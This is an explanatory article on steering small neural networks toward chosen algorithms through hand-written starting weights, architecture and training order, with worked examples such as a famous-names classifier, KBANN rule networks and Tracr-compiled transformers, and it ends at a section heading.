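# Steering a neural network towards a chosen algorithm through its starting weights, architecture and training order

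## How one task can have several solutions inside a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called its weights. A training method usually sets these weights by gradually adjusting them until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. Two trained networks can give the same answers but work quite differently inside, because most tasks can be solved by more than one algorithm, or step-by-step procedure.

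Steering a network means choosing a procedure for a task before training and trying to make the finished network use it instead of another solution. The designer can write all or part of the procedure into the starting weights, choose an architecture that suits it, or train the network's parts one after another instead of all together. Most of the direct evidence comes from networks far smaller than any commercial language model.

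### Weights, neurons and training

One hidden layer is enough to show the problem. The input is a list of numbers $x$. Each hidden neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A second set of weights then combines the neurons' values into the output:

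$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + b)$

$y = Ch + d$

The encoder, in the first line, turns the input into an internal code $h$, and the decoder, in the second line, turns that code into an answer. A neuron fires when its value is above zero. Without the ReLU, the two lines would reduce to one, and the network could only take weighted sums of its inputs.

Training needs a measure of error. The loss is a single number that is small when the outputs are close to correct on the examples. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers it:

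$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The computer repeats this update many times. The first $w$ is usually chosen at random, and this choice is called the initialisation.

A solution is a setting of the weights that performs the task well, and a network may have a great many. The basin of a solution is the set of starting points from which a given training method reaches it, so changing the learning rate can change the basin. A solution is a stable end point if training returns to it after a small disturbance of the weights. Plain gradient descent uses only the loss to determine its direction. When two solutions both bring the loss close to zero, the loss differs little between them, and which one training reaches depends on where it began and the path it took.

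### Same answers, different procedures

Two networks can have different weights and still follow the same procedure. Six hidden neurons can be arranged in 720 orders without changing what the network does. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. The procedure changes only when the network computes different intermediate quantities. A network's mechanism is what its trained weights compute between input and output.

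Two networks can give identical answers through different mechanisms. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small noisy networks, one recurrent (its units feed back into each other) and one a one-way chain. At the delay where the output appears, both respond to every input with exactly the same probabilities, so no number of trials on inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials.

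That pair is artificial, but ordinary training produces differences too. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a string of binary digits had so far contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of hidden units that carries the answer. They tested each group with an interchange intervention, copying its values from a run on one input into a run on another and checking that the output changed accordingly. For this to succeed more than 90% of the time, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

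They also examined ten training runs of a small language model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in random seed. All ten were 91 to 99% accurate at picking the right person's name to complete a sentence. In two runs, a single attention head (a component that moves information between words) was sufficient for this task. In another, the smallest sufficient group found had five heads.

These counts measure how widely a network spreads its answer, and two networks with different counts may still run the same procedure. The counts do show that a network's accuracy is weak evidence of how it works. Modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) is a clearer case, because researchers have found trained networks using two distinct procedures for it. But it is easier to start with a task so small that both of its procedures fit on a page.

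### Eight famous names

In a toy experiment from 2026, a network receives a first name and a last name and must output whether they name a famous athlete. There are eight athletes, including Babe Ruth, Serena Williams, Peyton Manning, Lionel Messi and Michael Jordan. The input has sixteen entries, one for each first name and one for each last name. The entries for the two given names are 1 and the rest are 0. Of the 64 possible pairs, 8 name one of the athletes and 56 do not.

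The researchers began with a construction, a network whose weights are written by hand rather than trained. It has six hidden neurons, each with a list of four athletes. A neuron has weight 1 from each first and last name on its list, weight 0 from all other names, and a bias of −1, so it fires only when the input's first and last names are both on the list. The first neuron's list is Ruth, Williams, Manning and Messi. For "Babe Ruth", its value is ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. It also fires for "Peyton Ruth", which combines Peyton Manning's first name with Babe Ruth's last name, so one neuron's firing isn't enough to identify an athlete on its list.

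The lists together determine whether a name is famous. Each athlete is on exactly three lists, and no two athletes are on the same three. The decoder counts the neurons that fire and subtracts 2.5, and a positive result means "famous". Manning is on lists 1, 3 and 5, so "Peyton Manning" scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which is correct. Ruth is on lists 1, 2 and 3, so "Peyton Ruth" fires only the neurons for lists 1 and 3 and scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, which is also correct.

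This additive procedure works for all 64 pairs. The neurons form three opposed couples (1 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 6), and every athlete is on exactly one list of each couple. This gives each athlete a three-digit binary code, and the eight athletes use all eight codes. The number of neurons that fire is the number of digits on which the codes of the first name's owner and the last name's owner match. It is 3 when they are the same person and at most 2 when they are not, so a cut-off of 2.5 separates true pairs from false ones. Twenty-four of the 56 false pairs fall only half a point below the cut-off. Each doubling of the number of athletes requires two more neurons, so 64 athletes need only 12.

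Six neurons here implement eight detectors. This is a small example of computation in superposition, in which a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons by sharing neurons between features that are rarely active together.

The second construction is subtractive and needs only two neurons. Each first name gets a unique score, and the matching last name gets the opposite score. For example, Babe has +1 and Ruth −1, Peyton +2 and Manning −2, Michael +3 and Jordan −3. The network adds the two scores to get a sum $s$. One neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ and the other $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$, and if either fires, the answer is "not famous". For "Peyton Manning" the sum is 2 − 2 = 0, so neither neuron fires and the answer is "famous". For "Peyton Ruth" the sum is 2 − 1 = 1, so the first neuron fires and the answer is "not famous".

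Together the two neurons compute the absolute value of $s$, and the network accepts a pair when that value is near zero. In exact arithmetic, two neurons are enough for any number of athletes, provided that no two athletes share a first or last name.

| Input | Additive: neurons that fire | Additive: score | Subtractive: sum $s$ | Subtractive: values of the two neurons | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
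| Peyton Manning | 1, 3, 5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 and 0 | famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 1, 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 and 0 | not famous |
| Babe Jordan | none | −2.5 | −2 | 0 and 2 | not famous |

Both constructions are right on all 64 pairs, so no test of their answers on those pairs can distinguish them. But their neurons retain different information about the input. In the additive network, each athlete can be identified from the pattern of firing neurons, and a later layer could use that pattern to look up, say, the athlete's sport. In the subtractive network, every famous pair produces the same two zeros, so the athlete's identity is lost.

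The two networks also break differently. Deleting one neuron from the additive network makes four famous athletes drop from 3 to 2 and fail, but lets no false pair through. With one neuron deleted from the subtractive network, all eight athletes still pass, but so do half of the false pairs. Given an empty input, the additive network outputs "not famous", while the subtractive one outputs "famous" because there is nothing to cancel.

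### What training did with the names

The researchers wrote the additive construction first and expected to find it in a trained network. They trained a six-neuron network on the task, a size chosen to leave little room for any other procedure. The trained network mixed two procedures. A couple of neurons added evidence for famous pairs, much as in the construction. Others had formed opposed pairs and counted against false combinations by cancelling scores. The researchers had not thought of this subtractive procedure before they found it in these weights, and they wrote the second construction afterwards. A designer who hopes to steer a network may therefore start with an incomplete list of rival procedures, even for a task with 64 possible inputs.

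They then trained networks with only two hidden neurons, using a LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative totals to a small fraction of their size where a ReLU would set them to zero. The cancelling trick still works, because the two neurons together give a V-shaped response with its lowest point at $s = 0$. The leak also lets a neuron with a negative total pass some gradient back to its weights.

These networks reliably learned the subtractive solution when their scores started out negative. They could also reach it from other starts, but they ran into local minima, where every small step raises the loss although a better solution exists further off. Escaping these minima took extra help, such as an aggressive cosine schedule for the learning rate, which varies the step size along a cosine curve, or the noise from computing each step on a small random batch of examples.

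To test whether the solution was stable, the researchers added random noise to every weight, in proportion to the weight's size. Noise of about 10% lowered the accuracy, but further training brought the network back to the perfect solution. Above that level, recovery became increasingly difficult. So once training has found the two-neuron solution, it can return there from nearby weights, but many ordinary starting weights don't lead there unless the training method is changed to suit. This is a qualitative finding about one very small task, and the 10% figure can't be assumed to hold for other networks.

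### Three ways to steer and three questions to ask

The experiment uses two of the three ways of steering. Starting with negative scores steers the network by initialisation. Cutting the hidden layer from six neurons to two steers it by architecture, because the layer is then too small for the additive construction, which needs six neurons for eight athletes.

The researchers did not try the remaining method, training order. One could write the six lists into the encoder, freeze it, and train only the decoder. With the usual losses, fitting the decoder alone is a problem without bad local minima. The code could not drift from the construction while the encoder was frozen, but it might once the encoder was unfrozen. For any of these methods, the natural comparison is the same network trained from ordinary random weights, since without that baseline nobody can tell whether the steering had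 an effect.

Three questions are also easily confused, although they need different evidence. The first is whether the network can run the procedure at all. A construction answers this, and for the names, two constructions show that it can. The second is whether training reaches the procedure. It may not, even if the network can run it. The six-neuron network had room for the purely additive solution, but training led to a different one. The third is whether the trained network really uses that procedure. Accuracy cannot establish this, for the reasons above, so one has to examine the network's internals.

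In 2025 Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model with 50 hidden neurons, whose task was to apply the ReLU function separately to each of 100 inputs, only a few of which were non-zero at a time. It had a lower loss than a naive network that handles 50 of the inputs and ignores the rest, which looked like evidence of computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture, which mixed other inputs into the labels that the network had to match. Without this mixing, the trained network no longer beat the naive one.

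The follow-up, *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), addressed the second question by comparing two losses on a version of the model without the mixing. Training with the usual squared error ($L^2$) produced the naive solution, which handles half the features perfectly and ignores the other half. Training with the fourth power of the error ($L^4$) produced a network that handled all 100 features about equally well. The 50 neurons therefore had room for a shared solution, but squared-error training did not reach it.

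The exponent in the loss can change which solution the loss favours. Suppose that the naive solution makes no error on half the features and an error of $e$ on the rest, and that the shared solution makes an error of $d$ on all of them. Squared error is lower for the naive solution when $e^2/2 < d^2$, that is, when $d$ is more than about 0.71$e$. The fourth-power loss is lower for the naive solution only when $d$ is more than about 0.84$e$. Between those two values, squared error favours the naive solution and the fourth power favours the shared one, so the designer has to know which solution the chosen loss favours.

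An evenly spread error is still only indirect evidence of a mechanism. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a theoretical study of computation in superposition, notes that several mechanisms are consistent with a layer that has far fewer neurons than features, and that trained networks need not use the mechanism theorists construct.

Looking inside a network does not always show which algorithm it uses either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The study searched every subset of neurons for values that matched the intermediate steps of a candidate algorithm. It tried only two candidates and found perfect matches for both. Because a network can pass the same test for the target algorithm and a rival, passing it for the target is weak evidence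 unless rivals are also tested.

### Why anyone would want to know the mechanism beforehand

The obvious alternative is to train a network in the ordinary way and then work out what it does, but this is hard even for tiny networks. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has published a collection of tiny trained networks as a challenge to interpretability, the field that tries to explain how networks work internally. According to Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, the largest of them that the group more or less fully understands has 32 parameters (weights and biases). The next largest on which it spent substantial effort has 432, and the group failed to understand it. For comparison, the six-neuron name network has 109 parameters if every neuron and the output have a bias.

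A designer who knows which procedure to expect can skip much of the search and go straight to checking. Figures from He and colleagues suggest how much work that might save. In an audit of seven language models, they certified 220 claims of the form "these few attention heads are enough for this task". Proposing the candidate heads and estimating their success rates took about 8 million interventions, while the certificates took about 340,000. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the search ran on stored values and the certificates on live runs, which take different amounts of compute. The saving also depends on the expected mechanism being the right one. If steering has failed without anyone noticing, the designer checks the wrong mechanism first.

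The other use is as test cases for methods that claim to split a network into meaningful parts, which need to be tried on networks where the right answer is known. The 100-input model above was built for this purpose, but for a while it served as a test case for a phenomenon it did not contain. Hand-written constructions avoid that mistake, but their weights tend to be much tidier than trained ones. The additive name network, for example, uses only zeros and ones in its encoder. A method might do well on such weights but badly on the messier values that training produces. A trained network that runs a known procedure would be a fairer test.

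How fair this is depends on whether the procedure resembles anything in the networks people want to inspect, which is disputed for shared neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, doubts that the neurons of a typical well-trained transformer (the architecture behind language models) are shared in this way, partly because the interference would cause too much noise. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. That does not quite rule out additive sharing, in which a neuron serves different athletes on different inputs but never two at once. One neuron they describe, in a language model with 8 billion parameters, adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the Gospel writer.

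## Writing a procedure into the starting weights

A designer can use a construction like the six-neuron name network as an initialisation by loading its hand-written weights and training from there. If the construction is already perfect, training has little to improve. More often, the designer has a procedure that is only roughly right and relies on examples to correct it.

The direct ways to write a procedure into the starting weights are to translate logical rules into neurons, compile a short program into weights, or derive the weights by hand. A less exact method is to train an existing network until its internal values resemble those of a compiled program. Copying a small trained network into a larger one also gives non-random starting weights, but they encode whatever procedure the small network happened to learn.

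### Turning rules into neurons

In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik's *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* presented KBANN, a method that turns a set of if-then rules into a network and then trains it on examples. Others had already shown how to build logical rules out of artificial neurons, but training the resulting network was new.

Their main test was to recognise promoters, short stretches of bacterial DNA that come just before a gene. The input is a string of 57 DNA letters, with four input neurons for each position (one each for A, G, T and C). The rules, taken from the biological literature, say that a sequence is a promoter if it satisfies both "contact" and "conformation". Contact requires a match in each of two regions, called minus-35 and minus-10 after their distance from the start of the gene. Each region has four patterns that count as a match, such as TTGACA.

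Every conclusion in the rules becomes a neuron with a logistic, or sigmoid, response, which squeezes any total $z$ into the range from 0 to 1:

$a = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$

To encode a rule in a neuron, KBANN gives a weight of $\omega$ to each condition that must be true and a weight of $-\omega$ to each condition that must be false. It sets the neuron's bias to $-(P - \tfrac{1}{2})\omega$, where $P$ is the number of conditions that must be true. For the rule "A if B, C and D, but not E", the bias is $-2.5\omega$. If B, C and D are true and E is false, the total is $3\omega - 2.5\omega = 0.5\omega$, and the neuron's output is near 1. If any one of these four values changes, the total falls to $-0.5\omega$ and the output is near 0.

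For a conclusion that follows from any one of several conditions, the weights are again $\omega$ but the bias is $-0.5\omega$, so one true condition is enough. When the alternatives are combinations of conditions, each combination needs its own neuron. Suppose that conditions 1, 2 and 3 together prove a conclusion, and so do 4, 5, 6 and 7. If a single neuron handled both groups, the weights in each group would have to add up to more than some threshold, so all seven would add up to more than twice the threshold. But the neuron must not fire for 1, 3, 4 and 7 together, or for 2, 5 and 6 together. The weights in each of these sets would have to add up to less than the threshold, so all seven would add up to less than twice the threshold, which contradicts the first requirement.

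So far the network computes only the rules. To make room for learning, KBANN adds inputs that an expert thinks relevant but the rules leave out, and spare hidden neurons if the user asks for them. It then links every neuron to all those in the level below, giving the new links a weight of zero. Finally, it adds a small random number to every weight and bias.

The random numbers are too small to change the network's answers, but the spare neurons need them to train properly. Two spare neurons in the same level with all their weights at zero produce the same output and receive the same gradient, so they stay identical after every update and are no more useful than a single neuron. With ReLUs, they would not train at all, because a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero has a gradient of zero for both sets of weights.

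### How exact the start should be

The formulas don't fix the value of $\omega$, but Towell and Shavlik usually set it to 4, which they found to work well. The choice affects how strongly a neuron's output responds to training. For example, a neuron that computes "both inputs are true" has two weights of $\omega$ and a bias of $-1.5\omega$, so the total is $0.5\omega$ when both inputs are true and $-0.5\omega$ when only one is. The slope of the sigmoid, $a(1-a)$, is the same at both points, and it determines how much the output changes when training slightly changes the total.

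| Weight $\omega$ | Output, both true | Output, one true | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.235 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

At a weight of 20 the neuron is an almost perfect logic gate, and gradient descent can barely change it. Suppose the rule is wrong and the correct output for two true inputs is 0. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for each weight is the output times the slope of the activation function. This gradient is 0.092 at a weight of 4 and 0.000045 at a weight of 20. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers each weight by about 0.009 if it starts at 4 and by less than 0.000005 if it starts at 20.

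Small weights have a drawback too, because they let errors build up from layer to layer. If two outputs of 0.88 go into another such neuron with a weight of 4, the result is 0.74. If two of those go into a third, the result is 0.48, which is below one half and so counts as false, even though every original input was true. With a weight of 8, the output settles at about 0.97 however many layers follow. A deep set of rules therefore needs larger weights than a shallow one, which makes it harder to correct.

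Towell and Shavlik ran into this problem, since their networks began with confident answers whether or not those answers were right. Their remedy was to change the loss. For a target $d$ of 0 or 1, the cross-entropy loss is

$L = -\left[d \log a + (1-d)\log(1-a)\right]$

and its gradient with respect to the total $z$ is simply $a - d$, because the slope cancels out. The wrong neuron above now gets a gradient of 0.88 at a weight of 4 and almost 1 at a weight of 20. They found that this loss improved both training time and accuracy on new examples. It only removes the slope at the output, however. The gradient for a hidden neuron still contains that neuron's own slope, so a very exact hidden rule remains hard to change.

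A designer may also want the opposite, a start that training does not change too freely. For this purpose Towell and Shavlik described a penalty on each weight's distance from its starting value $w_0$:

$\lambda \, \dfrac{(w - w_0)^2}{1 + (w - w_0)^2}$

The penalty on any one weight levels off at $\lambda$, so it penalizes a few large corrections less than many moderate ones. The reported experiments do not use this penalty.

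ReLU neurons have zero slope when they are off, though they do not flatten out at the top. In the additive name network, a neuron that receives only one name from its list has a total of exactly 0, where software normally takes the slope to be 0 too. Half-matches therefore send no gradient back to that neuron's weights. Two starting points that run the same procedure exactly can also respond very differently to training. Making a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias 10 times larger and its outgoing weights 10 times smaller leaves the network's answers unchanged. But plain gradient descent then changes the incoming weights 100 times more slowly in proportion to their size, and the outgoing weights 100 times faster.

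### What the rules were worth

On their own, the promoter rules are useless as a classifier, because they classify all 106 sequences in the data as non-promoters when 53 are promoters. After training, the KBANN network built from these rules made 4 errors in the original 1990 test, which held out each sequence in turn. An ordinary network with one hidden layer made 8, and a biologist's hand-refined method made 12.

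The rules helped most when examples were scarce. With small training sets, Towell and Shavlik found that KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's, both on promoters and on a second DNA task, finding the splice junctions where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA. With the largest training sets, KBANN's error rate was only about 4 points lower on promoters, and it was 2 points higher on splice junctions. The splice-junction result may be due to the sparseness of the rules for that task. Towell and Shavlik also suggested that the rules might keep the network from reaching a very different solution, which would matter only once there was enough data to find one.

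The ordinary network had a different architecture, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the architecture. Towell and Shavlik therefore also trained the rule-shaped network from random weights between −0.5 and 0.5 instead of the weights from the rules. This network trained more slowly than KBANN, made more errors on new promoter sequences, and did no better than the ordinary network.

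Towell and Shavlik tested whether the rules had helped only by identifying the right inputs. They took an ordinary network, linked it only to the inputs that the rules mention, and restored the other links a few at a time. The best of these networks beat the ordinary one but did worse than KBANN. KBANN's advantage seems to have come from the network's shape and starting weights together, which supply intermediate quantities such as "the minus-10 region matches" from the start of training.

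Bad rules can do harm. When Towell and Shavlik reversed 30% of the conditions in the promoter rules, KBANN did worse than an ordinary network. Irrelevant conditions mattered much less. KBANN still did better than the ordinary network when they added one irrelevant condition for every two in the original rules.

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) trained networks on an artificial task, starting them from altered versions of the rule "exactly two of these six attributes are present". They had hoped that a network with a bad start would learn like a randomly initialised one, which could learn the task from 47% of the 432 possible cases. Instead, seven of the 15 altered versions left the network in a local minimum, unable to fit even its training examples.

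### What became of the rules

Towell and Shavlik translated the trained networks back into rules to see what training had done. Their method groups each neuron's incoming links by similar weight, gives every link in a group the group's average weight, and deletes groups that don't affect whether the neuron is on. It then retrains the biases and writes out a rule for each neuron, where possible in the form "at least M of these N conditions".

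On the training examples, the extracted rules agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. But when the network was wrong, the rules agreed with it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions.

The promoter rules extracted from the trained network no longer included the conformation requirement. They kept the patterns for the two contact regions, but in a looser form. For example, one minus-35 rule now required any three of five letters. The trained network therefore no longer ran the procedure written into its starting weights, but one recognisably derived from it.

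Some of the loosening takes only a small change to the weights. With $\omega = 4$, a neuron that requires six matching letters has a bias of −22. Raising the bias to −18 makes five letters enough. After a simple change, and with "enough of these letters" in place of "all of these letters", the original rules are 93.4% accurate on the 106 sequences without any learning. Much of what the network learned from the examples may have been how strict the rules should be, which would make promoters a favourable case for this kind of steering.

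The extraction also assumes that a neuron keeps its meaning during training, so it gives the label "minus-10" to whatever the minus-10 neuron computes afterwards. Towell and Shavlik examined trained networks and found that the meanings were usually quite stable, but they did not test this with interchange interventions.

### Compiling a program

KBANN's rules classify a whole input at once, whereas a transformer works on a sequence of tokens (words, letters or other symbols) and has to move information between positions. It keeps a list of numbers at each position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers let a position take a weighted average of values from other positions. MLP layers, made of ordinary neurons, sit between the attention layers and work on each position separately.

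RASP, a small programming language that Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, has instructions that correspond to these layers. An elementwise instruction computes something at each position, as an MLP layer can. Two other instructions together perform attention: for each position, "select" specifies which positions to take information from, and "aggregate" averages a value over them. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

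One of their examples computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x" it gives these values:

| Token | is_x | Positions selected | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 and 2 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1 to 3 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1 to 4 | 1/2 |

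Tracr first represents the program as a graph of the dependencies between its variables. It then lists every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and maximum length are fixed. Next it translates each operation separately into an MLP or attention block, and assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, which no other variable may use. Finally, Tracr writes out the weight matrices.

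For this program the residual stream has 14 numbers per position. Twelve hold the input (the token, its position and a constant 1), one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. The architecture has to begin with an attention layer, but the program's first step doesn't need attention, so this layer does nothing. The first MLP layer acts as a lookup table and writes a 1 into is_x wherever the token is x. The second attention layer averages is_x over the selected positions and writes the result into frac_prevs. The last MLP layer does nothing.

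The averaging needs some care because attention gives even unselected positions some weight. It gives each position a score and converts the scores into weights by taking $e^{\text{score}}$ and dividing by the total. Suppose that selected positions score 1 and the others 0. At the letter c, leaving aside the marker that begins every sequence, the three selected positions get weights of 0.30 each and the final x, which should be ignored, gets 0.11. The answer is then 0.41 instead of 0.33. Tracr multiplies all scores by 100, which makes the weights of unselected positions negligible. This has the same trade-off as the AND neuron, since a position with a weight of about $e^{-100}$ also gets practically no gradient and would be hard to bring back into the average through training.

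### Why compiled weights make awkward starting points

Lindner and colleagues wanted compiled networks mainly to test interpretability methods and did not train them further on examples of a task. Others, however, have compiled faulty programs and used training to repair them. Compiled weights have some drawbacks as a starting point for training.

Compiled networks are sparse and wasteful because each variable has space reserved for it in every layer, even in layers that don't use it. Trained networks pack information more tightly. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained only one matrix, which translated between the large space and the small one. They could compress the fraction-of-x network from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting its performance.

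A network that sorts numbers gave a different result. After compression it was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The compiled version stored each number's target position by switching on one of several entries, while the compressed version seems to have stored it as a single number. This happened even though most of the weights were frozen and the loss included a term for matching the original layer by layer, two restrictions that ordinary training doesn't have.

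Layer normalisation is another obstacle. Most transformers rescale the residual stream at each position to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which alters any variable that stores information in its size. In the example above, frac_prevs is 1/2 at both the letter a and the final x. Normalising the 14 numbers changes it to about 0.61 at the a and 0.40 at the x. The two values differ because is_x is also switched on at the x. A later layer could no longer read the fraction directly. Lindner and colleagues removed layer normalisation from their transformers, but a designer who wants to write a procedure into an existing language model usually cannot.

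RASP also limits what a designer can write because it suits tasks with one definite output for each input, whereas a language model has to assign probabilities to many possible next words.

### Deriving weights by hand

A designer can work without a compiler by deciding which quantities each layer should hold and solving for the weights directly, as with the two name constructions. One preliminary experiment applied this to IsarStep, a benchmark in which a network has to supply a missing intermediate step in a computer-checked mathematical proof. The researcher set the parameters by hand, based partly on reverse-engineering and partly on thinking about the task, then fine-tuned the network.

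On a small version of the dataset, the network's first answer was right 6.1 percentage points more often than a randomly initialised network's, and its ten best answers included the correct step 9.1 points more often. It achieved most of a pretrained network's accuracy with only 18% as many modules.

These gains suggest that hand-made starting weights can help on a task much richer than eight athletes' names. They do not show that the fine-tuned network still ran the hand-made procedure. KBANN's promoter network also became more accurate, partly by dropping one of its rules. Pretraining gave higher accuracy than the hand-made weights, and it didn't require anyone to work out a procedure.

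### Distilling a program into a language model

*Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025) avoids having to fit compiled weights into an existing model. It uses a compiled program as a teacher for GPT-2-large, a 2019 language model, so the program's weights never enter the model. Related methods also train a network to match a program's internal values, and some check the causal links between those values.

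They compiled three programs: one that adds two numbers, one that counts the x's in a string, and one that checks whether every kind of bracket balances, ignoring how the kinds are nested. GPT-2 then trained on a loss with three equally weighted parts. One rewarded correct answers to the task. Another penalised changes to the model's predictions on ordinary text. The third compared the model with the program at each of the program's layers, after a learned linear map had translated GPT-2's residual stream into the program's much smaller one:

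$L_{\text{ALG}} = \dfrac{1}{k}\sum_i \left[1 - \cos\left(h^{\,i}_{\text{mapped}},\, h^{\,i}_{\text{compiled}}\right)\right]$

Here $k$ is the number of layers in the compiled program, and cos is the cosine similarity.

A model could score well on all three parts by carrying the program's values but solving the task some other way. To discourage this, Vergara-Browne and Soto intervened during training at the last matched layer. They kept the part of the residual stream that the linear map reads and swapped the rest with that of another example. The later layers could then get information about the current example only through the program's part.

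On held-out examples like those in training, the injected models were right 99.9% of the time on brackets, 99.2% on counting and 95.0% on addition. Models fine-tuned without the program did better on all three, with 100%, 99.8% and 99.7%. The models' ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed.

Harder tests can tell more about the procedure, because the compiled program solves some of them perfectly and cannot handle others.

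| Test | Can the compiled program solve it? | Injected | Fine-tuned only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets: last bracket removed | yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets: up to three times as long | no | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets: an extra, unseen kind | no | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Addition: carrying through every digit | yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition: four-digit numbers | no | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting: nothing but x's | yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
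| Counting: y replaced by z | yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Counting: up to three times as long | no | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The model's apparent success on the bracket tests, which Vergara-Browne and Soto take as a sign of better generalisation, is hard to interpret. Two of the three tests are beyond the compiled program, so the model cannot have passed them by running that program exactly. In the third, the right answer is always "no", which would also favour a model that leans towards "no". The failures are clearer. Replacing y with z makes no difference to a program that counts x's, but it cut the injected model's accuracy from 99.2% to 4.6%, so the model was not running the counting program on inputs slightly outside its training data.

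Vergara-Browne and Soto also checked whether the bracket model used the program's values. Adding noise to the directions that encode the program's answer did more damage than adding equally strong noise in random directions. This is evidence that the later layers use that part of the residual stream, but not that the model computes the program's intermediate steps in the program's order. Showing that would require interchange interventions on the individual variables.

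## Whether the chosen procedure is a stable end point of training

A designer who writes a procedure into the starting weights controls only where training begins. For example, KBANN's promoter network started with a rule about conformation but lost it during training. Which parts of the procedure remain depends on the shape of the loss around the starting weights and the size of the training steps.

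### What has to hold for training to stay

Take a construction with weights $w^*$ and shift the weights by a small amount $\delta$. The loss is then approximately

$L(w^* + \delta) \approx L(w^*) + \nabla L(w^*) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$

The Hessian $H$, a table of the loss's second derivatives, describes the curvature, which is how the slope given by the gradient changes as the weights change.

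If the gradient is not zero, some small step lowers the loss, so training moves the weights away from the construction. If the gradient is zero, stability depends on the curvature. When the loss curves upwards in every direction, the construction is at a local minimum, and training undoes a small disturbance. When the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, the construction is at a saddle point, and training stays there only until something disturbs the weights. In a direction with zero curvature, this formula can't determine whether the construction is stable.

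A network with two weights shows all of this. It multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$, and its task is to return the input unchanged, so every pair with $uv = 1$ is perfect. For an input of 1, half the squared error is

$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(uv - 1)^2$

The gradient is zero at each of these three points:

| Weights $(u, v)$ | Curvatures | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 and −1 | training leaves |
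| (1, 1) | 2 and 0 | training returns to a perfect pair |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 and 0 | training returns only if the learning rate is below about 0.02 |

The zero curvature at (1, 1) is harmless because it is in the direction where $u$ grows and $v$ shrinks to match, so the network keeps computing the same thing. After a disturbance, training may settle at a slightly different pair on the curve $uv = 1$. For steering, returning to the procedure matters much more than returning to the exact weights.

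The last row shows why stability depends on the training method. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent multiplies a small displacement by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the displacement shrinks only if $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda$. With a learning rate of 0.1, a displacement shrinks by a fifth at each step at (1, 1) but grows about ninefold at (10, 0.1), although both pairs implement the same procedure perfectly.

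Real constructions seldom meet the condition exactly. If the slope in some direction is small but not zero, the nearest minimum is roughly the slope divided by the curvature away. With a slope of 0.01, a curvature of 2 puts the minimum 0.005 away, which is negligible, but a curvature of 0.001 puts it 10 away, much too far for the approximation to be useful. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, adds a slope of this kind even when a construction makes no errors.

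Some losses never reach a minimum. Suppose the additive name network feeds its score into a sigmoid and trains with cross-entropy. Multiplying the decoder's weights and bias by 10 leaves all 64 answers correct and lowers the loss, and multiplying them by 100 lowers it further. The weights can grow without limit while the procedure stays the same. The formula also does not apply to this network's half-matches, because a ReLU has a corner at 0, where it has no second derivative.

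### Disturb, retrain and compare

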